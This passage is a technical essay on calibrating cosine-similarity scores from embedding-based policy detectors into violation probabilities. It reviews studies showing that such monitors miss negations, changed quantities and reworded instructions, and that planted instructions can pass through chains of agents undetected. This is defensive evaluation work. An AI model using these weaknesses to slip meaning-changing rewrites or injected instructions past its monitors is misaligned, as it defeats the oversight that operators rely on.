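If permitted emails have a mean cosine of 0.60 and violations a mean of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both classes, the curve's slope is 0.10/0.0025 = 40 and its midpoint is 0.65. An email with a cosine of 0.70 then has violation odds of e², or about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88. At a cosine of 0.60, the probability is 0.12. These figures assume equal class sizes. Unequal sizes shift the curve sideways but don't change its slope.

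The squared terms no longer cancel when the variances differ. They could easily differ for leaks, which range from near-copies of the rule to thorough rewordings. The table uses the same means as before but twice the standard deviation for violations.

| Cosine | Probability, both standard deviations 0.05 | Probability, violations 0.10 and permitted 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.00005 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.33 |
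| 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the last column, the probability falls as the cosine increases to about 0.57, and then rises. An email about the canteen menu that scores 0.40 would therefore be rated an almost certain leak. The arithmetic is correct, since a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 almost never produces a value four standard deviations below its mean, but the result depends on the far tails of two assumed distributions and on very little data. The slides on Platt's paper list two objections to fitting two normal distributions, this non-monotonic behaviour and the fact that real scores often aren't normal.

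Platt therefore fitted the S-curve to the labels directly. The normal assumption implies his curve, but the curve doesn't require it, and he based its shape on scores whose distributions looked closer to exponential. The normal assumption needs extra caution for a detector's score, which is usually the largest of several cosines, because maxima tend to have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution.

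### Why temperature scaling does not suit a cosine

Temperature scaling is the best-known calibration method for neural networks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced it as a version of Platt scaling with one parameter. A classifier's final layer produces logits, numbers that a fixed formula turns into probabilities, and the method divides every logit by a constant T before applying the formula. (This T is fitted after training, unlike the training temperature τ that affects where an embedding model puts its cosines.) In the two-class case,

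p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

Fitting this single number often calibrated image and text classifiers as well as or better than fitting more flexible maps. Guo and colleagues concluded that simple models correct miscalibration best.

The formula has no offset b. Logits need one less than cosines do, because training has already put their 50% point near z = 0. Without an offset, every positive cosine gets a probability above one half, even though nothing puts the 50% point of a cosine at 0. In the example with means of 0.60 and 0.70, choosing T = 0.35 gives the correct probability of 0.88 at a cosine of 0.70, but it gives 0.85 at 0.60, where the correct probability is 0.12. The temperature that minimises the log loss is about 4.3, which gives almost every email a probability of about 0.54.

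A model that produces match probabilities during training also needs the offset. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) trains a model on images and captions by classifying each possible pair as a match or not. The model multiplies the cosine by a learned factor that starts at 10 and adds a learned bias that starts at −10. Most pairs in a batch don't match, and without the bias the first training steps would go toward correcting for that imbalance.

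### Beta calibration

Kull and colleagues' own method replaces the normal distributions with beta distributions, which cover only the range from 0 to 1. Cosines run from −1 to 1, so Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, first rescales them to u = (s + 1)/2. The map is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + a ln u − b ln(1 − u))))

with a and b at least 0 so that the curve never falls. Any program for logistic regression can fit it, with ln u and −ln(1 − u) as the two inputs, although the operator has to check that neither coefficient comes out negative.

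The third parameter lets the curve rise at different rates at the two ends. Kull and colleagues tested the method on 41 datasets with two kinds of classifier, and it clearly beat Platt scaling where the classifier pushed its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Correcting those scores requires a curve that pulls extremes back to the middle, which Platt's family doesn't contain. Raw cosines have the opposite problem, because they crowd into a narrow band, so the experiment is weak evidence about which curve would suit them better.

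At a cosine of 1, Platt's curve stays below a probability of 1, while beta calibration with b above 0 reaches it, because −ln(1 − u) grows without limit as u approaches 1. Reaching 1 is useful when identical texts deserve the top score, as in Tacheny's study, where the target is a human rating of similarity. It is a fault when the target is a policy violation. If the colleague email is a word-for-word copy of a stored leak and the detector embeds only the body, beta calibration gives the email a probability of 1 even though it breaks no rule.

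### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the cosine rises. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. Guo and colleagues credit its use for classifier probabilities to Zadrozny and Elkan in 2002. Tacheny traces the algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, to a 1955 paper by Ayer and colleagues. ("Violators" here are neighbouring values in the wrong order and have nothing to do with policy.)

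The algorithm sorts the cases by cosine and starts with the labels themselves. Six emails in order of rising cosine might have the labels

0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1

Only the third and fourth are in the wrong order, since a violation comes before a permitted email. The algorithm replaces both with their average:

0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1

The sequence no longer decreases anywhere, so the algorithm stops. In a longer list, a new average can be lower than the value before it. The algorithm then pools them too, and continues until no value is out of order.

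The probabilities of 0 and 1 at the ends are overconfident, since each is based on only two emails. If 70% of emails at the highest cosines were violations, two randomly chosen ones would both be violations 49% of the time. Smoothing like Platt's would give the top group a probability of 3/4 instead of 1. A larger sample doesn't fully fix this, because even among ten thousand emails, the top value is exactly 1 whenever the highest-scoring email is a violation, and the bottom value is 0 whenever the lowest-scoring email is permitted. An agent that acts on expected losses would send any email assigned a probability of 0, however disastrous a leak might be.

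Isotonic regression also creates ties. The third and fourth emails had different cosines but now share a probability. One variant, *centred isotonic regression*, connects the steps with straight lines to avoid this.

### What comparisons of the maps have found

Of these comparisons, only Tacheny's used cosines. He fitted the three increasing maps to each of six embedding models, using 5,749 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and tested them on 1,379 other pairs. The raw cosines had an ECE between 0.042 and 0.359. After fitting, the ECE was between 0.013 and 0.039, and it differed by at most 0.004 between the three maps for any one model. The choice of map mattered only at the top of the scale. Platt's curve gave no pair a score of 0.9 or higher, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted nothing.

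This is good evidence that a curve with two or three parameters can correct the scale of cosine scores. But the curve was fitted to average similarity ratings, and cosine already ranked pairs much as people did. Tacheny warns that the calibrated score does not estimate the probability that a cached answer is correct. It does not estimate the probability that an email breaks a rule either.

The larger comparisons used the outputs of trained classifiers. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images. For two-class problems, three smooth logistic curves did best on average: Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration and a variant called quadratic scaling. Binning methods and plain isotonic regression did worse. Platt scaling fell behind when they applied it to probabilities instead of logits, so how well a formula works can depend on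 the scale of its input.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested five calibration methods on 21 classifiers in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*. Venn-Abers prediction, a method related to conformal prediction, reduced log loss the most, by 14.2% on average, followed by beta calibration at 13.7% and Platt scaling at 9.8%. Isotonic regression increased log loss slightly. Platt scaling helped in only about half of the cases, partly because strong classifiers were often already well calibrated, so a fitted curve could only add noise. A raw cosine does not start out calibrated, so it should gain more from any reasonable curve.

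Platt scaling is the sensible default with a few hundred labelled emails, and beta calibration can serve as a check near the top of the scale. Isotonic regression needs more labels than most companies have, but plotting its steps against the smooth Platt curve quickly shows whether the S-shape is badly wrong.

### Log loss, Brier score and the trouble with ECE

Log loss and the Brier score measure a map's error case by case, without bins. A violation assigned probability p adds −ln p to the log loss and (1 − p)² to the Brier score. Both are proper scores, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. For the Brier score, if the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative in p is 2(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q.

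Log loss and Brier score differ in how they treat confident mistakes. A leak assigned a probability of 0.01 has a log loss of 4.6 and a Brier score of 0.98. At 0.0001, the log loss doubles to 9.2 while the Brier score barely changes. At 0, which isotonic regression readily produces, the log loss is infinite. Berta and colleagues rank methods by Brier score for that reason. Log loss's heavy penalty is arguably useful for a safety filter, since a leak assigned zero probability is the error that matters most, but a single mislabelled email can then determine which method ranks best.

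ECE is harder to trust than either score because it depends on the bins. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that binning can only make calibration error look smaller, since overestimates and underestimates within a bin cancel. They applied Platt scaling to an image classifier and, with 15 bins as in earlier work, measured an error of about 0.02. With finer bins, they found that the real error was at least twice that. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) computed ECE for the confidence that the language model GPT-5.2 stated in its answers to exam questions. Going from 10 to 20 bins changed the result by up to about 13%.

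Small samples cause the opposite error, making a well-calibrated map look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated map gives ten emails a probability of 0.1. Often zero or two of them will be violations instead of one, and the expected gap between the observed share and 0.1 is 0.07. With a thousand emails, it is below 0.01. Lane notes that the ECE of an unchanged model therefore falls as the test set grows. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) reports that with little data, a perfectly calibrated model can get a worse ECE than a mediocre one. According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), bins with equal numbers of cases are less biased than bins of equal width. They also suit cosine-based maps, which tend to give most emails a very low probability.

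Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, show that no estimator can remove the problem entirely. For any estimator of the squared error, there is some population on which its average is far off, however large the sample. These populations are unusual, because the true share of violations jumps up and down between almost equal predictions. For well-behaved maps, they propose a measure without bins. It sorts the cases by predicted probability, takes the difference between label and prediction for each, multiplies each difference by the next one in the order, and averages the products. If the map is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel on average. If the map's predictions are too low throughout a run of emails, or too high throughout, the products are mostly positive.

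A practical evaluation of a detector reports the Brier score and log loss next to those of a constant forecast at the base rate, and includes a reliability diagram with the number of emails in each bin. ECE alone can mislead badly. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's study, the constant forecast scored best of the 21 models on a measure of this type.

### How many violations a fit needs

Kumar and colleagues show that, in general, a curve with a few parameters needs a number of labeled cases proportional to 1/ε² to bring the calibration error down to ε, provided that its family contains a good curve. Histogram binning, which reports the share of violations in each of B score bins, needs a number proportional to B/ε². Halving the error takes four times as many labels with either method, and ten bins need about ten times as many labels as a simple curve.

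The rate leaves out a constant factor, and for rare events the number of labelled violations limits the accuracy of the fit. In the normal example, 25 labelled violations give their mean cosine a standard error of 0.05/√25 = 0.01. If the sample mean is 0.71 or 0.69 instead of 0.70, and everything else is known exactly, the fitted slope is 44 or 36 instead of 40. The probability at a cosine of 0.70 stays at 0.88 in both cases, but at 0.60 it becomes 0.08 or 0.17 instead of the true 0.12. A company that holds every email with a probability of 0.1 or more would therefore let an email with a cosine of 0.60 through if the sample mean were 0.71, and hold it if the mean were 0.69.

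If one in a hundred emails is a leak, finding 25 violations requires labeling about 2,500 random emails, and finding 100 requires about 10,000. Many operators will be tempted to label only the emails that look suspicious.

### When only flagged emails get a label

A detector that is already running produces labels without extra work, because the officer reads every email it holds. Those labels make a poor calibration set because they cover only scores above the detector's threshold. If the threshold is a cosine of 0.7, the fitted curve can still be right above 0.7, since the score alone decided which emails the officer saw. Below that, the curve is an extrapolation whose accuracy depends on the assumed S-shape.

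The problem gets worse if the operator counts every released email as permitted. The reworded email, with its low cosine, then enters the calibration set as harmless. The curve drops towards zero below the threshold, which makes the next version of the detector even less likely to stop such emails.

Choosing which emails to label by anything other than their cosine distorts the curve everywhere. Suppose 200 emails have a cosine near 0.65 and 20 of them (10%) are leaks. If the officer labels only the 60 that a second filter found suspicious, and 15 of those are leaks, the fitted curve will give a probability of 25%. Labeling more emails chosen the same way would narrow the uncertainty around 25% without correcting the error.

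The remedy is to label a random sample of the unflagged emails and weight them. If the officer reads every flagged email and 2% of the rest, each email in that 2% counts 50 times in the fit. This removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. If 9,900 unflagged emails include 60 leaks, a 2% sample contains 1.2 leaks on average, and about three samples in ten contain none. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, and reducing the weights there to match, finds more leaks in that range for the same effort.

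### What the fitted probability refers to

Even with many randomly sampled labels, the curve estimates P(violation | cosine) only for the population that supplied the emails. The 0.88 at a cosine of 0.70 is an average over every email with that score, including some that anyone would clear immediately after seeing the recipient. If one curve is used for all exemplars, the 0.88 is also an average over them. vCache, a system that reuses stored language model answers, instead fits a separate sigmoid for each stored prompt.

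The curve still cannot improve the ranking or reduce the refinement loss, and Berta and colleagues point out that a map that merges scores can even increase that loss. Isotonic regression does raise AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on the six example emails, but only because it was fitted to their labels, which let it tie the one pair that the cosine had ranked wrongly. This gain disappears on new emails. Better discrimination requires further information, such as a second input to the logistic regression that records whether the recipient works for the company.

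## Whether similarity tracks violation at all

A calibration map is useful only if the score ranks leaks above harmless mail, and there is reason to doubt that a similarity detector's score does.

1. The detector measures how closely two texts resemble each other.
2. Whether an action breaks a rule depends on negation, quantities, permission and context.
3. Two cases can therefore have the same cosine and different labels.
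4. A function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, so no function of the cosine can separate those two cases.

The outsider and colleague emails are such a pair if the detector embeds only the body. But a single pair is little evidence of how well a detector works. If such pairs were rare, a curve fitted to the cosine would still give most leaks a high probability and most harmless emails a low one. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much embeddings change with negation, quantities, permission and context, which researchers have to measure.

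### How topic can swamp the property of interest

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, criticise researchers who treat a cosine as a direct measure of something else, such as the novelty of a paper. They imagine an ideal model that stores the property of interest in one part of the vector, c, and everything else, such as topic and style, in another part, z. The cosine between two texts is then

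cos = (c₁ · c₂ + z₁ · z₂) / (√(|c₁|² + |z₁|²) √(|c₂|² + |z₂|²))

Suppose every vector has length 1, with |z|² = 0.95 and |c|² = 0.05. Two texts on the same topic with opposite properties have a cosine similarity of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while two texts on unrelated topics that agree on the property have a similarity of 0.05. The similarity is higher for the pair that differs on the property, even though the model has stored the property perfectly.

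In the email example, the property is whether customer data leaves the company. A reminder to staff that quotes the rule, "do not send customer records outside the company", would score close to 1 against the rule without violating it.

Li and colleagues recommend testing for discriminant validity, which means checking that a score follows the property of interest and doesn't follow the nuisance.

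### Negation, word order and quantities

"I can't send you the customer records you asked for" shares most of its words with the outsider email, but it is a refusal and breaks no rule. Two sentences can also differ only in a number, yet only one of them breaks the rule. If the company relaxes its rule to allow samples of up to ten records, "Attached are 8 customer records" is permitted, but "Attached are 800 customer records" is still a violation.

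*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of negation from US federal regulations. The original sentence states that additional funding may be available. Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original under the SONAR embedding model. Inserting "not" instead gives 0.98, so the contradiction scores higher than the harmless change.

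*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines a model that embeds both images and text, and subtracts the vector for each concept from the vector for its negation. The differences point in similar directions for different concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62, so the model does encode "not". But each difference is only about 31% as long as an embedding. Two vectors of length 1 that lie a distance d apart have a cosine of 1 − d²/2, so a concept and its negation would still have a cosine of about 0.95.

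Training embedding models on negated and reordered sentences helps only partly. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, explain why these models have difficulty telling "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". A search model has to place a sentence near other texts about dogs, men and bites, which pushes its embedding towards a sum of the vectors for those words, and a sum is the same in any order. They trained four embedding models on extra examples of negated and reordered sentences, training them to place these further from the originals. Cosines fell for negation and for swapped spatial relations, but the gain for swapped roles was less clear. The models also got worse at searching other collections, by 8 to 9% for three and 40% for the fourth. A small network that compared sentences token by token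 was much better at rejecting the altered ones.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains an encoder to place "I will go to school" nearer to "I will probably go to school" than to "I will not go to school". This makes sense for general meaning but may not suit a guard on instructions, because weakening "must" to "should" is also a hedge and can undo a rule.

Embedding models are even weaker on numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differ only in the number. A model is correct if the question has a higher cosine with the answer that meets the condition. Across 13 models and 18 number formats, the average accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Models built on large language models did somewhat better, at 56%, and one, NV-Embed-v2, reached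 74% on numbers like 0.8. For four-digit integers, the average was 50%. A cosine is therefore little help with a rule that limits the number of records.

### Permission that leaves no trace in the text

Unlike negation and quantities, permission may not appear in the email. If the other firm has signed a data-sharing agreement, the outsider email is lawful with exactly the same wording.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this case in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. Each of its fifty scenarios places one complete operation, such as a refund, in two contexts that authorise it and two that don't. The refund might be allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes the delegation. A detector that embeds only the operation would give all four contexts the same cosine, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

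The task is possible. Two of the eight reviewers that Jing and colleagues tested, both language models that read the policy and the evidence, matched all 160 test labels. A classifier with fixed content-safety categories allowed all 80 lawful requests, but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Reading the policy wasn't always enough, since another language model that read the same material allowed 58 forbidden requests.

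An operator could embed the evidence of permission along with the email. The cosines would then differ, but perhaps only slightly, because an agreement and its cancellation share most of their words, as a sentence and its negation do.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, by Charles Xiao, states that if two situations look identical to a detector but the policy permits one and forbids the other, any fixed decision is wrong in one of them, and random guessing is right half the time on average. Xiao built 64 such pairs. A detector that used only the transcript got 64 of the 128 decisions right, and one that also used the policy got all 128. The proposition applies to every detector that lacks the policy, even a very capable language model, but not once the relevant fact is in the input.

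Scores that don't measure similarity can have the same weakness. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested a score that estimates how far an agent's action depends on outside text rather than on the user's request. In 24 matched cases, the user authorised the same action (such as a transfer to Alice), and only the source of one detail (such as her account number) changed. When the detail came from a legitimate lookup rather than the user, the score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases. On average, it moved further than when the action itself became unauthorised.

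A related test used harmful and benign tasks that share the same tools. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, paired each harmful task for an agent with a benign one on the same topic. In one pair, the harmful task is to order a forged passport and the benign one is to report a lost passport to a consulate. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, ran their safety monitor on 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks from this benchmark. The monitor uses rules and a small statistical model, not cosines, and it received each task's list of tools but not the request. It flagged about 124 harmful tasks and 120 benign ones (recall 0.705, precision 0.508). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.591, lower than the 0.667 it would have scored by flagging every task.

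A detector that embedded the requests would have more information to use, since the two passport requests are worded differently. But it would need to respond more to their difference in purpose than to their shared topic, which is one reason to train classifiers on benign cases that cover the same topics as the violations.

### Frias's two-by-two test

People tend to reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, and to restate it by replacing most of the words. Frias measured word overlap as the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. A natural reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a faithful full rewrite about 0.06. If a test set contains only these two kinds of variant, a low score on it could mean that the model misses the meaning or that it responds to the wording.

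Frias separated the two by giving every original sentence four variants. For the email rule, they might look like this.

| | Mostly the same words | Mostly different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Do not send any customer records outside the company | Client data must stay in-house |
| Opposite decision | Do send customer records outside the company | Feel free to share client data with other firms |

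The audit covers two tasks: deciding whether two hypotheses are distinct, and deciding whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. Each task has ten originals, which gives ten pairs in each cell. Nine configurations of seven embedding models scored all 80 pairs.

The cosine tracked the wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.975 and 1.000 for every configuration when comparing columns within each row. It tracked the decision much less closely, with an AUROC between 0.440 and 0.815 when comparing rows within each column. One of the configurations is used in a working system whose drift guard Frias also audited. It scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, which is about chance.

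Test sets usually compare reversals in mostly the same words with agreements in mostly different words, which would have given a much worse result. On those pairs, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.040 in the rest. In the 13, every reversal was closer to its original than any agreement was. But when word overlap was held constant, reversing a sentence moved its embedding further than restating it did in 29 of 36 comparisons. So most of these models encode something about the decision, but differences in wording can hide it.

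When reversals and paraphrases both had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, the two strongest encoder configurations separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 across the two tasks. This is good evidence that cosine similarity can sometimes reflect negation. The result is hard to use, however, because the best threshold depends on the overlap. From the low-overlap pairs to the high-overlap pairs, the best cosine threshold moved by between 0.11 and 0.56, with a median of 0.26.

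The test was small, with only ten pairs per cell. Most of the individual confidence intervals include chance, and even the AUROC of 0.900 has an interval from 0.73 to 1.00. One annotator supplied the labels, and one language model generated all the sentences as short instructions in a single style. The results support the contrast between wording and decision much more strongly than the ranking of the models.

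### A guard that caught none of 56 changes

Frias then tested the drift guard itself, at its cosine cutoff of 0.60, on 56 rewrites that broke the meaning and 15 that kept it. The guard caught none of the 56. Their cosines ran from 0.832 to 0.9997, all well above the cutoff. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness and scored 0.9608.

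A different threshold would hardly have helped. Even when Frias chose the threshold on the test data, balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of permitted cases that pass) never exceeded 0.58, where random guessing gives 0.5. On the second of the two test sets, the AUROC was 0.442 for negation, and it was lower still for changes like "must" to "should" (0.125) and for changed quantities or units (0.067).

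Three repairs also failed. Frias fitted each of the first two on the two-by-two pairs and then froze it. The second test set came from a separate writing session with no access to the first set or the code, so it tests whether a repair works on another author's texts.

| Repair | First test set | Separately written test set |
|---|---|---|
| Better embedding model, balanced accuracy | 0.485 | 0.433 |
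| Logistic regression on cosine and word overlap, balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Model trained to judge logical entailment, AUROC | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The logistic regression is the most relevant repair because it is a calibration map with a second input. In principle, it could learn that a cosine of 0.90 is reassuring when the words differ and uninformative when they are nearly the same. Frias predicted that it would pass. It failed because the link between wording and meaning changed between the two sets. Word overlap in faithful rewrites ranged from 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and from 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. A company that tested the repair only on its own examples would have seen a score of 0.750 and installed a tool that performed close to chance.

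The direction of that link can reverse. Kersting and colleagues had a language model rewrite passages from the federal regulations. Their prompts asked for faithful versions that stayed very close to the original wording, and for unfaithful versions that contradicted the original or radically warped it. A plain cosine comparison had an AUROC of 0.919. Frias's guard had an AUROC of 0.267 on the separately written test set. The studies used different models and tasks, but the instructions to the writers probably explain much of the gap. In Kersting's study, the unfaithful texts also tended to look different, while in Frias's they looked almost the same. An AUROC for a cosine is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the test cases were written.

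Frias's audit is strong evidence against the one deployed guard it tested, and weaker evidence about others. Its separately written texts came from another session with a language model rather than from an independent human author.

### Word overlap and the trouble with proxy labels

Xiao's experiment tests DonkeyRail, the guardrail that combines three word-overlap scores. DonkeyRail uses no embeddings, so its error rates don't carry over to a cosine detector. The study is still useful because it defines harm by what happens next, independently of the wording.

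In the experiment, an agent retrieves several records, one of which contains an instruction, not from the user, to do a harmless sum. The first agent's reply goes to a second agent, and the second agent's reply goes to a third. The first reply counts as harmful if both later agents carry out the sum on new numbers. Legitimate replies come from separate tasks, half of which explicitly ask the agent to quote a record or reuse it as a template.

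One of the two language models tested produced 19 harmful replies out of 72. The guardrail missed 8 of them and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. Of those 70 false alarms, 68 were on quotation and template tasks. If those tasks made up a tenth of the legitimate replies instead of half, the false-positive rate would be about 9% rather than 36%. The other language model produced no harmful replies, but the guardrail flagged 98 of its 192 legitimate ones.

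Xiao then raised the threshold until it produced no false alarms on 192 legitimate calibration replies. On new templates and record formats, the stricter threshold removed most of the detections, catching only 1 of the 19 harmful replies, and still flagged 15 of 192 legitimate ones.

Yet the same guardrail had an AUROC of 0.998 on its original test set, where each text was labeled by whether it contained a particular phrase. That is a proxy label, an easily checked stand-in for the property of interest. In Xiao's experiment, none of the first agents' replies contained the phrase, not even the harmful ones.

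A proof in the paper shows that a high AUROC on a proxy guarantees nothing about the target. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy label marks every case above 0.5 as a violation. The AUROC for the proxy is 1. Now let the true label match the proxy label with probability a, independent of the score. For a = 0.7, 70% of true violations and 30% of permitted cases fall in the upper half of the scores. A comparison of a random violation with a random permitted case then has three possible outcomes.

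- The violation is in the upper half and the permitted case in the lower half, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The violation scores higher.
- Both are in the same half, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The violation scores higher half the time.
- The violation is in the lower half and the permitted case in the upper half, with probability 0.09. The violation scores lower.

The AUROC for the true label is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. In general it equals a, so it can take any value from 0 to 1 while the proxy AUROC stays at 1.

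The proxy distorts calibration in the same way. A map fitted to it would give every case above 0.5 a probability of 1, although the true probability for those cases is 0.7, and the map would still appear perfectly calibrated when tested on more proxy labels.

A company could easily make this mistake by searching old emails for the words "customer records" as a quick way to collect labelled leaks. Cosine similarity would predict those labels well because both depend on wording. But the search would mislabel the colleague email as a leak and miss the reworded one.

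The proof rules out a guarantee, but a proxy can still be good enough. Xiao also shows that the two AUROCs must be close if violations have nearly the same score distribution under both labels, and permitted cases do too. To check this condition, the company needs true labels for at least a sample of its mail.

### Calibrating an inverted score

An AUROC of 0.267 means the score usually ranks violations below permitted cases. The effect of calibrating such a score depends on whether the calibration curve is allowed to decrease as the score rises.

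Isotonic regression does not allow a falling curve. Suppose six rewrites, in order of rising drift, have the labels

1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0

Of the six, the three with the least drift are violations. The algorithm keeps pooling until all six have the value 0.5, the base rate. The same happens in any population where the share of violations falls steadily as the score rises, because the closest curve that never falls is a flat line at the base rate. If the score is inverted over only part of its range, the fit is flat there and can still rise elsewhere. Beta calibration also gives a flat line on a fully inverted score, because its two slope parameters cannot be negative.

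Platt scaling has no such restriction in ordinary logistic regression software. Swapping the means in the earlier example with normal distributions makes leaks average 0.60 and harmless emails 0.70. This could happen if harmless mail often quotes the rule and leaks are mostly reworded. The slope then changes from 40 to −40, and the probability of a leak falls from 0.88 at a cosine of 0.60 to 0.12 at 0.70.

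Both maps can be well calibrated on the population that supplied the labels. The flat map gives every item the same probability, so its AUROC is 0.5. The falling map reverses the ranking by similarity, which turns an AUROC of 0.267 into 0.733, and it will score better than the flat map on log loss and the Brier score. An operator who looks only at these measures would choose the falling map.

That choice is absurd for a drift guard, because the falling curve gives its highest probability of violation to a drift of zero, and a rewrite with no changes cannot have altered the instruction. It also gives a low probability to a thorough rewrite that reverses the meaning. The curve reflects how one group of writers makes mistakes, and Frias's failed repair shows how quickly such a pattern can change with the author.

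A negative slope is therefore a reason to examine the cases before using the calibration map. With few labelled violations, the slope may be due to chance. If it persists in a larger sample, the detector is probably responding to something other than the violation, such as how heavily people edit a text.

### Ordering cases for review

Defenders of similarity scores can reply that a detector only needs to rank messages for review. If a company has time to read only a fifth of its outgoing mail, any score that orders the mail better than chance will put more leaks near the top of the queue and save work, even if the score isn't a probability.

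How much it saves depends on the AUROC. The table assumes that violations are rare and that scores follow normal distributions with the same spread in both groups.

| AUROC | Where a score reached about this value | Violations found by reading the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Frias's guard, separately written texts | 4% |
| 0.50 | Random order | 20% |
| 0.72 | Xiao's harmful replies against failed ones | 49% |
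| 0.90 | Frias's best encoder at matched overlap | 83% |

An AUROC of 0.72 is too weak for blocking emails automatically, but it would let the data-protection officer find about half the leaks by reading a fifth of the emails. The reply therefore holds for some detectors. It fails for a guard with an inverted score, because reading the highest-scoring items first is then worse than reading at random.

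The benefit also depends on the permitted cases in the queue. The AUROC of 0.72 comes from comparing harmful replies with other replies to the same kind of planted instruction. When Xiao compared the harmful replies with legitimate ones, including the authorised quotations and templates, the AUROC was 0.64. In an earlier round with different legitimate tasks, it was 0.41. A company whose staff often quote records could find its queue full of harmless quotations.

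Even a good ranking puts some violations at the bottom, perhaps including the reworded email, and an officer who always starts at the top will never reach them. The company needs a random sample of unflagged emails to fit its curve. Reviewing that sample would occasionally uncover one of these violations, and would also show whether the ranking still works.

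## How the rarity of violations changes the probability

Suppose the officer fits a map on a sample in which half the emails are leaks, and the map gives one email a 90% probability of being a leak. If only one in a hundred of the company's outgoing emails is a leak, an email with the same cosine has about an 8% chance of being one. Each number can be correct for its own population. Converting one to the other is simple arithmetic, but the operator has to know the base rate, which is hard to measure when violations are rare.

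### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let π be the base rate, f₁(s) the density of cosine s among violations, and f₀(s) its density among permitted emails. Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 | s) = π f₁(s) / [π f₁(s) + (1 − π) f₀(s)]

The probability that the email is permitted has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other leaves

P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s) = [f₁(s) / f₀(s)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the score is among violations than among permitted emails. In a sample with equal numbers of violations and permitted emails, the prior odds are 1, so a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, means a likelihood ratio of 9.

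| Base rate | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 10% | 1/9 | 1 | 50% |
| 1% | 1/99 | 0.091 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 1/999 | 0.009 | 0.9% |

Counting emails gives the same answer. At a base rate of 1%, 100,000 emails include 1,000 leaks and 99,000 permitted emails. If 9% of leaks and 1% of permitted emails fall in a narrow band of cosines, the band holds 90 leaks and 990 permitted emails, so 8.3% of the 1,080 emails in the band are leaks.

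With logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the correction becomes a sum:

logit(p in use) = logit(p in calibration) + logit(base rate in use) − logit(base rate in calibration)

For the 1% case this is 2.20 − 4.60 − 0 = −2.40, which converts back to 0.083. On a Platt curve, the correction changes only the offset b. In the earlier example, permitted emails average 0.60, leaks average 0.70 and the slope is 40. The 50% point moves from a cosine of 0.65 to 0.765 at a base rate of 1%, and to 0.82 at 0.1%. The detector still ranks emails as well as before, but only about one leak in ten scores above 0.765, so at a base rate of 1% the rest get a probability below one half.

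The best cosine threshold also rises as violations become rarer. A company that considers a leak nine times as bad as a delayed email holds every email with a probability of 0.1 or more of being a leak. If leaks and permitted emails are equally common, that means a cosine threshold of about 0.595, which catches 98% of leaks and holds 54% of permitted emails. If only 1% of emails are leaks, the threshold is 0.71, which catches 42% of leaks and holds 1.4% of permitted emails.

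### When the correction is valid

The formula assumes that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same when the base rate changes, which statisticians call label shift or prior shift. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak, in which each disease causes the same symptoms as before but one has become more common, so the same symptoms should lead to different predictions. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) notes that even the best possible classifier for balanced data needs the correction once the class proportions change.

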